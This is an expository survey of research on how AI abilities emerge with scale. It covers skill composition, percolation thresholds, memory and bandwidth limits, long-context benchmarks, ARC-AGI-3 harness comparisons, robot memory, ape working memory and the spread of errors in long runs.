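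Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.61 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because writers could often have chosen a different next word. Arora and Goyal call the loss above 1.61 the excess, and assume that wrong answers closely track it. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the excess is 0.44. Multiplying both numbers by ten halves the excess to 0.22, although total loss falls only from 2.05 to 1.83. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large fall in mistakes. This increase in scale takes about 100 times as much computation, because the computation needed for training grows with both parameters and data.

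Fewer mistakes overall wouldn't guarantee competence at most skills if the mistakes could all fall on the same ones. Arora and Goyal rule this out by assuming that each text draws *k* skills at random. Suppose a model fails on a share θ of texts. At least 1 − α of the skills then have no more than βθ of their texts among the failures, provided that

*H*(θ) < *k*θ × KL(βα, α)

The entropy *H*(θ) reflects the number of possible sets of failed texts. KL, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate so many failures on the same skills. For example, if each text needs eight skills and the model fails on 10% of texts, then for at least 80% of skills, it succeeds on at least 69% of the texts that need that skill.

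Now suppose a tenfold increase in scale halves the failures to 5%. If we randomly join the texts two at a time, at most 10% of the joined texts contain a failure. Each joined text draws on 16 skills, which form eight random pairs. The calculation is the same as before, with pairs in place of single skills, so for at least 80% of pairs, the model succeeds on at least 69% of the joined texts that use the pair. Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for groups of four skills.

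Going from single skills to groups of eight would take three such increases, or about a million times as much computation. The theory guarantees at least this rate of progress, so actual progress could be faster. It contains no threshold in scale at which the ability to combine skills suddenly appears, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

The theory assumes that texts combine skills at random, which is a strong assumption because contract law, for example, usually appears with formal English. The theory also can't predict how fast loss will fall in a particular field, such as mathematics. It does predict that models learn skills better from more demanding texts. In the example, increasing the number of skills per text from eight to 16 raises the guaranteed success rate from 69% to 76%.

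### Skill-Mix

Ten thousand basic skills can form about 4 × 10^14 groups of four, far more than the number of texts in any training set. A model that can handle even a tenth of these groups must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Skill-Mix* by repeatedly picking *k* skills at random from a list and asking a model to write a text that used all of them. A list of 100 skills would give about 75 million groups of five, so a model is unlikely to have seen most of them combined. OpenAI's GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers calculated that it was probably producing combinations absent from its training data.

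This supports the claim that large models can combine skills in new ways. It doesn't test the predicted rate of improvement, which would require models that differ only in scale. The number of skills is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical and a logical one. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) makes this point in a study of models fine-tuned on texts combining up to three skills and tested on up to five.

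### How separate clusters join up

Percolation theory describes how a genuine critical point can arise. If a builder starts with a million unconnected towns and adds roads one at a time between randomly chosen pairs, the roads at first create many small clusters of connected towns. When the average number of roads meeting at each town passes 1, one cluster begins to grow much larger than the others.

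| Roads built | Average roads per town | Towns in the largest cluster | Pairs of towns with a route between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 0.9 | under 1% | almost none |
| 550,000 | 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 750,000 | 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 80% | 63% |

Suppose we follow roads outward from one town. The search soon dies out if each newly reached town leads to fewer than one further town on average, but it can reach a large part of the country if each leads to more than one. With an average of *c* roads per town, the largest cluster contains a share *S* of all towns, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*). When *c* is below 1, the only solution is *S* = 0. As *c* rises above 1, *S* grows quickly but without a jump, so only its rate of growth changes abruptly.

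The number of usable routes grows much faster than the number of roads. When the builder goes from 450,000 roads to 750,000, an increase of two-thirds, the share of connected pairs rises from almost nothing to a third. Similarly, if a model can use indirect connections between the things it has learned, a few more examples could give it many new combinations.

### Percolation in an artificial language

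Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, looked for such a threshold in a small transformer. They invented a language with its own grammar, 900 nouns (called entities) and 18,000 properties, and divided the entities and properties into ten separate classes. Each entity could have only the properties of its own class, much as a telephone can't walk in English. The training sentences showed each entity with only 15% of those properties. The model learned to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words.

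The model learned the grammar within about 100 training updates. At around 1,000 updates, it went from almost never choosing subjects and objects that fitted the verb to always doing so. The loss dropped at the same point, so the scoring can't have created the jump. Soon afterwards, the model also got much better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words. Lubana and colleagues use the term "emergence" only for cases like this, in which several tasks improve suddenly because the model has learned a rule they share.

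Matching entities with descriptive properties took longer. For thousands of updates, accuracy stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, then rose to between 30% and 35%. The model could have reached at most 20% by memorising the pairs in the training sentences, so it must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

Lubana and colleagues explain this last change by percolation. In their network, an entity is linked to a property if the two have appeared together in a training sentence. Suppose the model has read that men walk, lawyers walk and men are stoic. A path then runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", and the model could infer that lawyers can be stoic too. "Telephone" and "ring" belong to a separate cluster, so no path connects "lawyer" to "ring".

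The threshold can be calculated with the same reasoning as for the towns. With *E* entities, *K* properties and a share *q* of all possible links in place, an entity leads to *qK* properties on average, and each of those leads to *qE* entities. Two steps along the network therefore multiply the number of entities reached by *q*²*EK*. This exceeds 1 when *q* is greater than 1/√(*EK*), or when there are more than √(*EK*) links. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 links. Most properties still have no links at that point, so the threshold marks the beginning of generalisation.

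If links accumulate steadily during training, quadrupling the number of properties should double the number of updates before accuracy begins to climb. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found this square-root relationship both in the model's accuracy and in the probabilities it gave to valid properties. The model began learning grammar at the same point each time, as expected, since grammar doesn't depend on the number of properties.

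Unscrambling descriptive sentences didn't follow the prediction. The point where it began to improve scaled with *K*^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold. In the 2024 version of the paper, Lubana and colleagues reported that doubling the number of entities raised this exponent from 1.5 to nearly 2, while the exponent for matching stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation for the unscrambling result, but suspect that the model must also learn a procedure for using what it has learned about the classes.

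Percolation thus explains well how one threshold moves. It doesn't predict the exact update at which the climb begins, since that depends on how much text the model needs to learn a link. The theory also doesn't cover the most abrupt jump in the experiment, which was in matching subjects and objects to verbs.

### From words to skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) applies the same idea to skills. Two skills are linked if a model has met them together often enough and has already learned the simpler skills they depend on. The model can perform a task if paths of links connect all the skills the task requires. As computation and training data increase, one large cluster of linked skills forms, and most combinations become possible within a narrow range of scale. Nayak and Varshney point out that Arora and Goyal's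 theory has no such phase transition.

A model may still be unable to do a task that needs several skills until well after the threshold. When 58% of skills belong to the main cluster, a random group of five lies entirely inside it only about 7% of the time. At 80%, the figure is about a third. Nayak and Varshney also expect performance to level off after basic skills connect and to rise again when more advanced ones do, so a plateau wouldn't mean progress had ended.

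Their key assumption is that a model that can combine skill A with B, and B with C, can also combine A with C. The experiments on stored facts give some reason to doubt this. Karmim and colleagues' models knew individual facts about a group of people but almost never combined them unless the training text had already done so for that group.

### Abrupt skills and a smooth average

Skills can also appear abruptly one at a time, without a shared threshold. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) studied this with puzzles called multitask sparse parity. In each puzzle, a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Another part of the input identifies the puzzle, but the network has to learn which positions matter. If three positions matter, knowing two of them doesn't help, because the third can always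 reverse the answer.

Some puzzles appeared in the training data much more often than others. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly as the researchers increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the training time.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the mathematics. In their model, the strength of a skill is the product of two adjustable numbers. While both are small, each makes the other grow slowly. As they get larger, they speed each other up, until the skill is complete. If skill *k* makes up a share *f* of the training data, its strength after training time *T*, as a fraction of full strength, is

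1 / (1 + *C*e^(−*cfT*))

where *C* and *c* are constants. This is an S-shaped curve, and a skill that appears half as often takes twice as long to learn. In one experiment, the frequency of the *k*th skill was proportional to *k*^−1.6. The second skill therefore took three times as long as the first, and the fifth took 13 times as long.

With a very long list of such skills, the first accounts for 44% of the total loss, the first ten for 82%, and the hundredth for 0.03%. A developer watching only the loss would not notice when the model learned the hundredth skill, although a test of that skill would show accuracy jumping from chance to nearly perfect. Even though the model learns each skill abruptly, the total loss follows a smooth power law, proportional to *T*^−0.375.

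Nam and colleagues tested their model against a small two-layer network. They fitted one constant to a network that learned a single skill, then predicted when a network with five skills would learn each of them. The predictions matched the network's behavior well as the researchers varied training time, data and network size. They found an equivalent result for training time in a transformer.

Each example in these puzzles needs only one skill, which Nayak and Varshney consider unrealistic for ordinary text. If a task needed all five skills, a model could do it only after learning the rarest one, which would take 13 times as long as learning the first.

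### Evidence from full-size models

Of these studies, only Skill-Mix used full-size commercial language models, and it tested whether they could combine skills, not how that ability grew. The experiments on multiplicative emergence, percolation and sparse parity used small models, and all their data was artificial except the celebrity photographs. Lubana and colleagues suggest that future work look for percolation thresholds in the saved training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models.

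More recent work has mainly extended the theory. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) represents how easily a model can combine a skill with others as the probability that the skill belongs to the largest cluster. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a solvable model of learning from examples in a prompt. In it, a simplified transformer memorises its training tasks if they are too similar and learns to handle new ones if they are varied enough, which would be another threshold set by the training data.

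Researchers could distinguish some of these accounts by testing skills separately and together. If missing skills are the obstacle, a model's success rate on a combination should be roughly the product of its success rates on the separate skills. A model that lacks connections between skills may be good at each one and still fail to combine them. Karmim and colleagues' results point to missing connections, but their models were small and their questions were chains of facts. Repeating this comparison on large models, with independent skills and at several stages of training, would show whether missing connections also delay abilities in commercial systems.

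## How much a system can hold and use at once

A system may have every skill a task requires and still fail because it loses track of the material. A lawyer checking a 300-page contract for contradictions may read carefully and know contract law well, but if she has forgotten clause 12 by the time she reaches clause 240, she will miss a conflict between them.

Memory span depends on three separate limits. State size is the amount of information a system can store about what it has read. Bandwidth is the amount it can bring together in a single computation. Usable context is the share of a long text that it uses correctly. With the contract on her desk, the lawyer doesn't have to remember it, but she can still compare only a few clauses at a time and may overlook some.

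### Counting bits

Some networks read a text one token at a time and keep only a summary of fixed size, called the state. The LSTM, a design from 1997, works this way, and so do newer state space models such as Mamba. Their memory doesn't grow with the length of the text, so they need relatively little computing power to run on long inputs.

Counting gives an upper limit on how much a fixed-size state can hold. Suppose a model has to read *n* random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768 and then repeat them. Since 32,768 is 2^15, each token carries 15 bits, and there are 2^(15*n*) possible texts. A state of *m* bits has only 2^*m* possible values. If 15*n* is greater than *m*, at least two texts must leave the model in the same state. The model will then give the same output for both, so it must get at least one wrong. A state of 8 million bits can therefore hold at most 533,333 of these tokens.

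*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger version. Each state leads to one output, so the model can repeat at most 2^*m* of the 2^(15*n*) texts correctly, and its success rate can't exceed 2^(*m* − 15*n*). If the text is one token too long, it needs 10 bits more than the state has, and the model succeeds at most once in 1,024 attempts. If it is two tokens too long, the limit is once in 34 million.

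This is a hard limit, but exact-match scoring exaggerates the failure. A model could store the first 533,333 tokens and guess the rest, and its score per token would barely change. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so the state can hold more of it. If a text compressed to 5 bits per token, the same state could hold three times as many tokens.

Transformers avoid this limit by keeping a list of numbers for every earlier token, so their memory grows until the text fills the context window. But each new token takes more memory and computation than the last.

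### Copying in practice

Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long random strings. It finds the last few tokens it has written in the original string, then writes the token that follows them. This fails only if that sequence occurs more than once. In a random string of *L* letters, the chance that some sequence of *n* letters repeats is less than *L*²/26^*n*. For 300 letters and sequences of five, the chance is under 0.8%.

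Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers with about 160 million parameters needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model, and the LSTM never learned the task. Accuracy on whole strings rose sharply during training, but the researchers attribute the sharpness to the logarithmic axis and to exact-match scoring. Accuracy per letter rose more smoothly.

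When models trained on strings of at most 50 tokens had to copy longer ones, the fixed-state models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately. A transformer with a specially designed position encoding remained almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. It seemed to use the lookup method from the proof. Its accuracy held when the researchers planted repeated sequences of up to four tokens and began to fall with repeats of five.

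How much a model has to store also depends on whether the question comes before or after the text. In one test, models read a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to write what followed that sequence in the string. The fixed-state models did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because any part of the string might have mattered. When the sequence came first, they did perfectly on longer strings, since they could ignore everything that didn't match.

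The same weakness appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave Pythia transformers and Mamba models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. On lists of 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). The largest Mamba model also failed completely to copy 300-token passages of shuffled words.

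But the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their state to store texts of this length, so the counting limit can't have caused these failures. The models had apparently not learned to use their state for exact copying. State size sets an upper limit on performance, and a trained model may fall far below it. Jelassi and colleagues recommend hybrid designs that add an attention-like mechanism to a fixed state.

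### Tasks inside tasks

For some tasks, one more item of memory makes a whole class of problems solvable. Suppose a system reads opening brackets of several kinds and has to close them in the right order. After "( [ {", it must write "} ] )", so it has to hold one item for every bracket that is still open. The memory it needs depends only on how deeply the brackets are nested, so a text that repeats "( ) [ ]" a thousand times never needs more than one item.

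A system with room for two items can close all the brackets in any text nested at most two deep, however long the text is. On any deeper text, it loses at least one bracket and has to guess. There are 16,796 ways to nest ten pairs of brackets, and the table shows how many of them a system can handle with room for a given number of items.

| Items held | Structures within reach | Share of the total |
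|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.006% |
| 2 | 512 | 3% |
| 3 | 4,181 | 25% |
| 4 | 9,842 | 59% |
| 5 | 14,041 | 84% |
| 6 | 16,016 | 95% |

Increasing capacity from two items to four raises the share from 3% to 59%. Greater accuracy on single brackets wouldn't have the same effect, because a system that can hold only two items can't hold a third.

Subgoals nest in the same way. Suppose someone needs tape to post a parcel, but the tape is in a locked shed and a neighbour has the key. If they can hold only two of these goals at once, they may come back with the tape but forget what they needed it for. Searching for a plan can need far more memory, because the list of untried options may outgrow any fixed store.

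### What has to cross from one part to another

A transformer stores every token in its window, but it must still bring the relevant information together to produce an answer. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much information a task requires a model to move.

They cut the text at an arbitrary point. The model may carry across the cut only a summary of the earlier part, of at most *a* bits, and at most *b* individual tokens from it. It has to prepare the summary without seeing the later part, because information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. It can choose the individual tokens after seeing the later part, but must judge each one separately. A task is easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, wherever the cut falls, and hard if the required amount grows with the length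 of the input.

| Task | What has to cross the cut | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Report the digit at a given position | 1 token | easy |
| Decide whether two strings are identical | 1 bit and 1 token | easy |
| Find one earlier number that cancels the last one | 1 token | easy |
| Find two earlier numbers that together cancel the last one | an amount that grows with the input | hard |
| Decide whether a string of *n* digits has more ones than zeros | about log₂ *n* bits | hard |
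| Decide whether a network has a route between two points | an amount that grows with the network | hard |

A single mismatch is enough to show that two strings differ, so comparing them is easy. Finding two numbers that cancel a third is hard because whether either one is useful depends on the other.

The bracket task fits the same scheme. With two kinds of bracket and nesting up to depth *d*, a system has to distinguish 2^(*d*+1) situations, including one where it has already met a mistake, so a summary of *d* + 1 bits is enough. Any fixed depth is easy in the formal sense, but each extra level takes another bit.

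Counting ones and zeros shows how a small gain in bandwidth can greatly extend what a system can do. A summary of *w* bits is enough for strings of up to 2^*w* digits, so one extra bit doubles the maximum length. Problems about routes through a network are more demanding, because either the summary or the number of selected tokens has to grow at least roughly as fast as the cube root of the number of links.

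Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 100 examples at each length, without having them write out their reasoning. Most models did well on the easy tasks at every length, but none did so on the hard tasks, where even the large models did no better than guessing with 200 items.

Depth can't explain why the models failed to decide whether ones outnumber zeros, since a single gate of the kind that defines TC0 can do it. A lack of room can't explain it either, since a count up to 200 fits in 8 bits and the list of numbers for one token can hold over 100,000 bits. Schnabel and colleagues conclude that models can pass on only a little exact information, but don't know why. They suggest that this limit might even help a model to generalise in ordinary language.

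The theory describes how requirements grow, so it can't predict failure at specifically 200 items. It also leaves out other sources of error, such as how a model splits text into tokens. Still, it predicted which of two similar-looking practical tasks would be harder. The models could usually find one negative hotel review among positive ones, which needs little information to cross the cut. They did much worse at deciding whether most of the reviews were positive, although a baseline model could judge each review correctly when it saw them separately.

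A model that writes out its steps needs to hold less at once. If it writes a running total after each digit, for example, it needs only the latest total and the next digit. Schnabel and colleagues prove that 2 bits and 3 tokens per step are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve, if the model can write as many steps as it needs. In their tests, reasoning limited to about 250 words helped a little. Without that limit, OpenAI's o3 did extremely well on the hard tasks, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well. These two models sometimes wrote more than 10,000 tokens, compensating for low bandwidth by using much more context.

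### How much of the window is usable

Many leading models have context windows of about 256,000 tokens or more, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). Researchers have doubted for years that models can use all of that space. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues introduced RULER, a set of tests that measure the "real context size" of long-context models. Schnabel and colleagues adapted one of its tasks, in which a model must follow a chain of variable assignments through a program.

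A common test, which asks a model to find one sentence hidden in a long text, can make the model's memory look much better than it is. Independent mistakes on separate facts compound just as mistakes on separate steps do. If a longer text lowers a model's accuracy per fact from 98% to 95%, its score falls by 3 points on tests that need one fact, but from 36% to 8% on tests that need 50.

*LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents while increasing the length of the description of their environment. At 8,000 tokens, most models completed over 70% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Accuracy fell quickly as the description grew. The leading commercial models began to outperform the open ones at around 32,000 tokens, and were two to three times as accurate with still longer descriptions. Most of this difference would not have appeared in a test that used only short descriptions.

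Some of it may have come from how the agents worked. The commercial models collected far more output from their tools, so they may have had more of the relevant information. An agent's context also fills up with its own earlier mistakes, which can lead to new ones.

Models can go from good results to very poor ones even when the input length stays the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on artificial tasks of 128,000 tokens. The commercial models did fairly well on several basic versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the researchers made the tasks harder without making them longer. No single number of tokens can therefore describe a model's usable context. The researchers usually limited output to 16,000 tokens, which may have left too little room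 for reasoning on the hardest versions. The models tested are also older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may do better.

### Memory outside the network

A system can also keep information outside its context and read it when needed. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, to use two tools. One reads a chosen range of tokens from a document, and the other calls a fresh copy of the model with any prompt. Each call could use only 8,000 tokens. On OOLONG-synth, a long-document benchmark, this system did as well on documents longer than 40,000 tokens as GPT-5.4, which had a million-token window.

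Suppose each call of this kind reads 5,000 tokens and returns a 50-token summary. Another call can then read 100 of these summaries, which together cover 500,000 tokens, and a third level of calls can cover 50 million. A model that learns to make such calls could quickly go from handling short documents to handling very long ones, even though its context window stays the same.

This works only if each call can return a short summary. Checking whether most of 10,000 reviews are positive requires each call to return only two numbers. Checking whether a large network has a route between two points may require each call to list which entry points in its part of the network connect to which exits, and that list could be nearly as long as the original input. Sandlund trained the model on artificial data specifically to use these tools, so the result doesn't show that any small model could do this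 with the right software.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September 2026, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize published a direct comparison of two ways to manage context. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. Humans can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI designed for the model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

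| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but at different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is the same, the gap ranges from about 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort.

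The model and the games were the same, so most of the difference must have come from what the system carried from one turn to the next. The Standard result alone could have led someone to conclude that Astra was unable to solve over a third of the benchmark, when it actually needed a different way to keep its earlier work. On the cases it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, possibly because it often had to work things out again when it had only its notes.

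The comparison doesn't show how much memory the games require, because the two harnesses differ in more than how much information they keep. The adapter both preserved hidden reasoning and compressed the conversation, and ARC Prize did not report the effect of each separately. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work with these features, which would put it at a disadvantage without them. The Standard scores also don't rise steadily with effort, since Astra scored twice as high with effort set to "none" as with "low".

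The two scores also don't measure progress over time or Astra's lead over other models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize treats that harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different companies, and on it Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

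Astra's notes give some idea of how a system can make good use of limited memory. Astra invented a shorthand for the games that recorded in a few characters where objects were, what each control did and which moves remained. A short description of the current state can replace a long history of the game, as long as it includes everything that will matter later.

### When a longer memory changes the best strategy

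More memory can also change how a system should act. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. At each decision, the network predicts a series of movements, and the robot carries out some of them before it looks again. Robots trained this way have usually done better when they carry out several steps without looking, even though looking more often should help them correct mistakes.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that this is mainly because the robots remember too little. Most such robots use only the last one or two camera images. A human demonstrator might pause for a second before gripping a table leg, but a robot with two images can't tell how long it has been pausing. Waiting seems equally reasonable each time it looks, so it may hover over the leg until time runs out. Committing to several steps in advance gets it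 past the pause.

In a simulated furniture task, a robot that could remember two images did best when it carried out six steps at a time. As Zeng and colleagues increased its memory to 20 images, the best number of steps fell, reaching one or two with 16 or 20 images. Robots that learned from a scripted demonstrator that needed no memory did best with one step at a time, even when they could remember only two images. This supports the explanation that the earlier short-memory robots had been missing information about the past.

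They found the same reversal in two tasks with real robots: tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight plastic bag.

| Images in memory | Pill, 2 steps at a time | Pill, 8 steps | Paper, 2 steps at a time | Paper, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the improvement in the best result, from 75% to 90% for the pill and 80% to 85% for the paper, could be due to chance. The change in the best strategy is more convincing because it also appeared in all four simulated tasks. Here, a longer memory span improves control fidelity because a robot that remembers enough can check its work more often without performing worse.

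A longer memory didn't always help. Both real robots did worse with 12 images than with 8 when they looked every two steps. Zeng and colleagues explain that a longer history gives the network more to learn, so it requires more demonstrations. In simulation, long memories were much more useful with 1,000 demonstrations than with 200. With 1,000, the best long-memory robot succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best robot with two images.

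### The argument from apes and humans

Psychologists and anthropologists have long debated whether a modest increase in working memory could explain the large differences between human and ape thought. Working memory is the information that a person or animal keeps active while using it. The psychologist Nelson Cowan has estimated that adults can hold about four meaningful items in working memory.

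Read (2008), in *Working Memory*, argues that chimpanzees can hold only two or three items in working memory, and that this prevents them from thinking recursively. Recursion means applying a procedure to its own result, as when someone puts a sentence inside another sentence and has to keep the outer one in mind while building the inner one. If Read is right, our ancestors gained a new kind of thinking when their working memory grew by a few items.

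His best-known evidence comes from chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones. At Bossou in Guinea, they have to manage three loose objects: the nut, a hammer stone and an anvil stone. Of 29 chimpanzees aged three or over, seven never learned, although they watched others do it. They tried using only two of the objects, for example by putting a nut on the anvil and hitting it with a hand. Chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire use roots or flat rock as anvils, so they have only two loose objects to manage, and all of them crack nuts.

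Read considers other explanations for why some chimpanzees don't crack nuts. Having a mother who didn't crack nuts can't be the reason, because two such mothers had offspring who learned. Stealing from others doesn't fit well either, since no chimpanzee that had learned was known to have stopped. But the number of items a chimpanzee must hold in memory depends on how one describes the task. Other researchers describe it as two steps, placing the nut on the anvil and then hitting it, which would require holding only two items at a time. There are also few direct measurements of working memory in great apes, so Read has to infer its size largely from behaviour that also depends on experience and motivation.

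In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) propose that human brains can store more information than other animals' brains can, and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject the idea that one special ability, such as language or understanding other minds, set humans apart. A general increase in capacity could make longer and more abstract rules learnable in many areas at once.

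Species differ greatly in how quickly they learn simple tasks. Chimpanzees took 2,208 attempts to reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd one out of three objects, monkeys took 3,508, and children aged three to five took about 203. Species also differ in how they learn. When researchers repeatedly swap which of two objects hides a reward, some apes learn the general rule that the reward has moved, while lemurs and their relatives have to learn each swap from scratch.

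Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe experiments that are hard to reconcile with Read's view that other primates lack recursion altogether. Researchers taught people and macaques sequences of symbols they could continue either by nesting or by simple order. People tended to nest them, and children with better working memory did so more often. The macaques learned to nest them too, but only with extra training. Crows and their relatives did at least as well as the macaques.

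Humans aren't very good at deep nesting either. Most people struggle with "The editor the lawyer the client hired phoned resigned", which contains only two embedded clauses. Species may therefore differ in how deeply they can nest and how easily they learn to do it, with no particular number of items at which recursion appears.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory predicts that other species will partly succeed at almost everything, so it fits many results but gives little indication of exactly where extra capacity should produce a new ability. Human children also grow up with language and teaching, which makes it hard to separate the effects of capacity from those of experience.

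The comparison with AI systems is loose, since a language model can store hundreds of thousands of tokens and still fail to keep an exact count of 200 digits. A model's bandwidth may be a closer counterpart to human working memory than its context window is. But AI researchers can give a system more memory and test it again, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. Zeng and colleagues, for example, changed how many images a robot remembered while keeping the task and the demonstrations the same.

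## How errors spread, and how a system recovers from them

A system with a long memory keeps its mistakes as well as its correct work. An early mistake may lead to others, or the system may notice it later and correct it. The formula *p*^*n* leaves out both possibilities because it treats every mistake as independent and permanent. Two simple models, meant only as illustrations, show roughly how much this matters.

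### Catching errors

In the first model, a system makes errors at a rate of *e* per step, but it catches and undoes a share *c* of them at no cost. Only the errors it misses can ruin the task, and these occur at a rate of *e*(1 − *c*). The 50% horizon is therefore about

*H* = ln 2 / (*e*(1 − *c*))

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
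| 0% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 139 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |

A system's horizon doubles each time it halves the share of errors it misses, so there is no critical point. Learning to catch half of all errors doubles the horizon, and going from catching 90% to catching 99% makes it ten times as long.

Checking can also do harm. When errors are rare, even a checker that seldom spoils correct steps can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the system catches 90% of its errors but spoils 1% of the steps it got right. About 1.1% of finished steps are then wrong, and the horizon falls to 63 steps, which is worse than not checking at all. If it spoils only 0.1% of correct steps, the horizon is about 350 steps.

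### When errors cause more errors

In the second model, each error causes *m* further errors on average. A wrong figure in a budget, for example, may lead to two bad purchases. The original error causes *m* errors, those cause *m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total, including the original, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

The critical point is *m* = 1. Each series of errors dies out below this value, while above it the expected number of errors keeps growing for as long as the run lasts.

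The value of *m* depends partly on how long an error stays in the system's context. Suppose that while an error is there, it gives each later step an extra 2% chance of going wrong. Then *m* is 0.02 times the number of steps the error stays there.

| Steps an error remains | *m* | Total errors per original error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 50 |
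| 51 | 1.02 | no limit |

Better repair can therefore take a system across a critical point. If the system has a 1% chance per step of finding and removing an error, the error lasts about 100 steps and *m* is 2. At 4%, it lasts about 25 steps and *m* is 0.5. The system crosses the critical point when its chance of removing the error passes 2% per step, the rate at which that error causes new ones.

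Even above the critical point, many errors stop spreading. If each error causes a random number of further errors, averaging 1.1, the chain started by a single error has an 82% chance of dying out. The calculation is the same as for the largest cluster of towns. A few harmless mistakes are therefore weak evidence that a system is below the critical point.

The spread of errors matters in work that tolerates some mistakes or allows time to fix them, such as running a shop, but not when the first mistake already ruins the task.

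### Models that copy their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task allows a close look at how errors spread. They gave the models the knowledge (a table of numbers) and the plan (which number to add next), so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

Besides counting runs without a mistake, Sinha and colleagues measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total on a given turn, even if that total was wrong. A wrong total carried forward therefore doesn't count as a new mistake. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

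The two likely reasons were that the text was getting longer and that it was filling up with the model's own errors. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the history of earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

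Length affected larger models much less. When the history contained no errors, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100. But errors in the history still made them less accurate, so greater size had not solved self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning explains why a run gets worse after its first mistake. But the original test counted a run as a failure at that first mistake, when the model had no earlier mistakes to copy, so self-conditioning can't explain why even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the test, usually failed within 15 turns.

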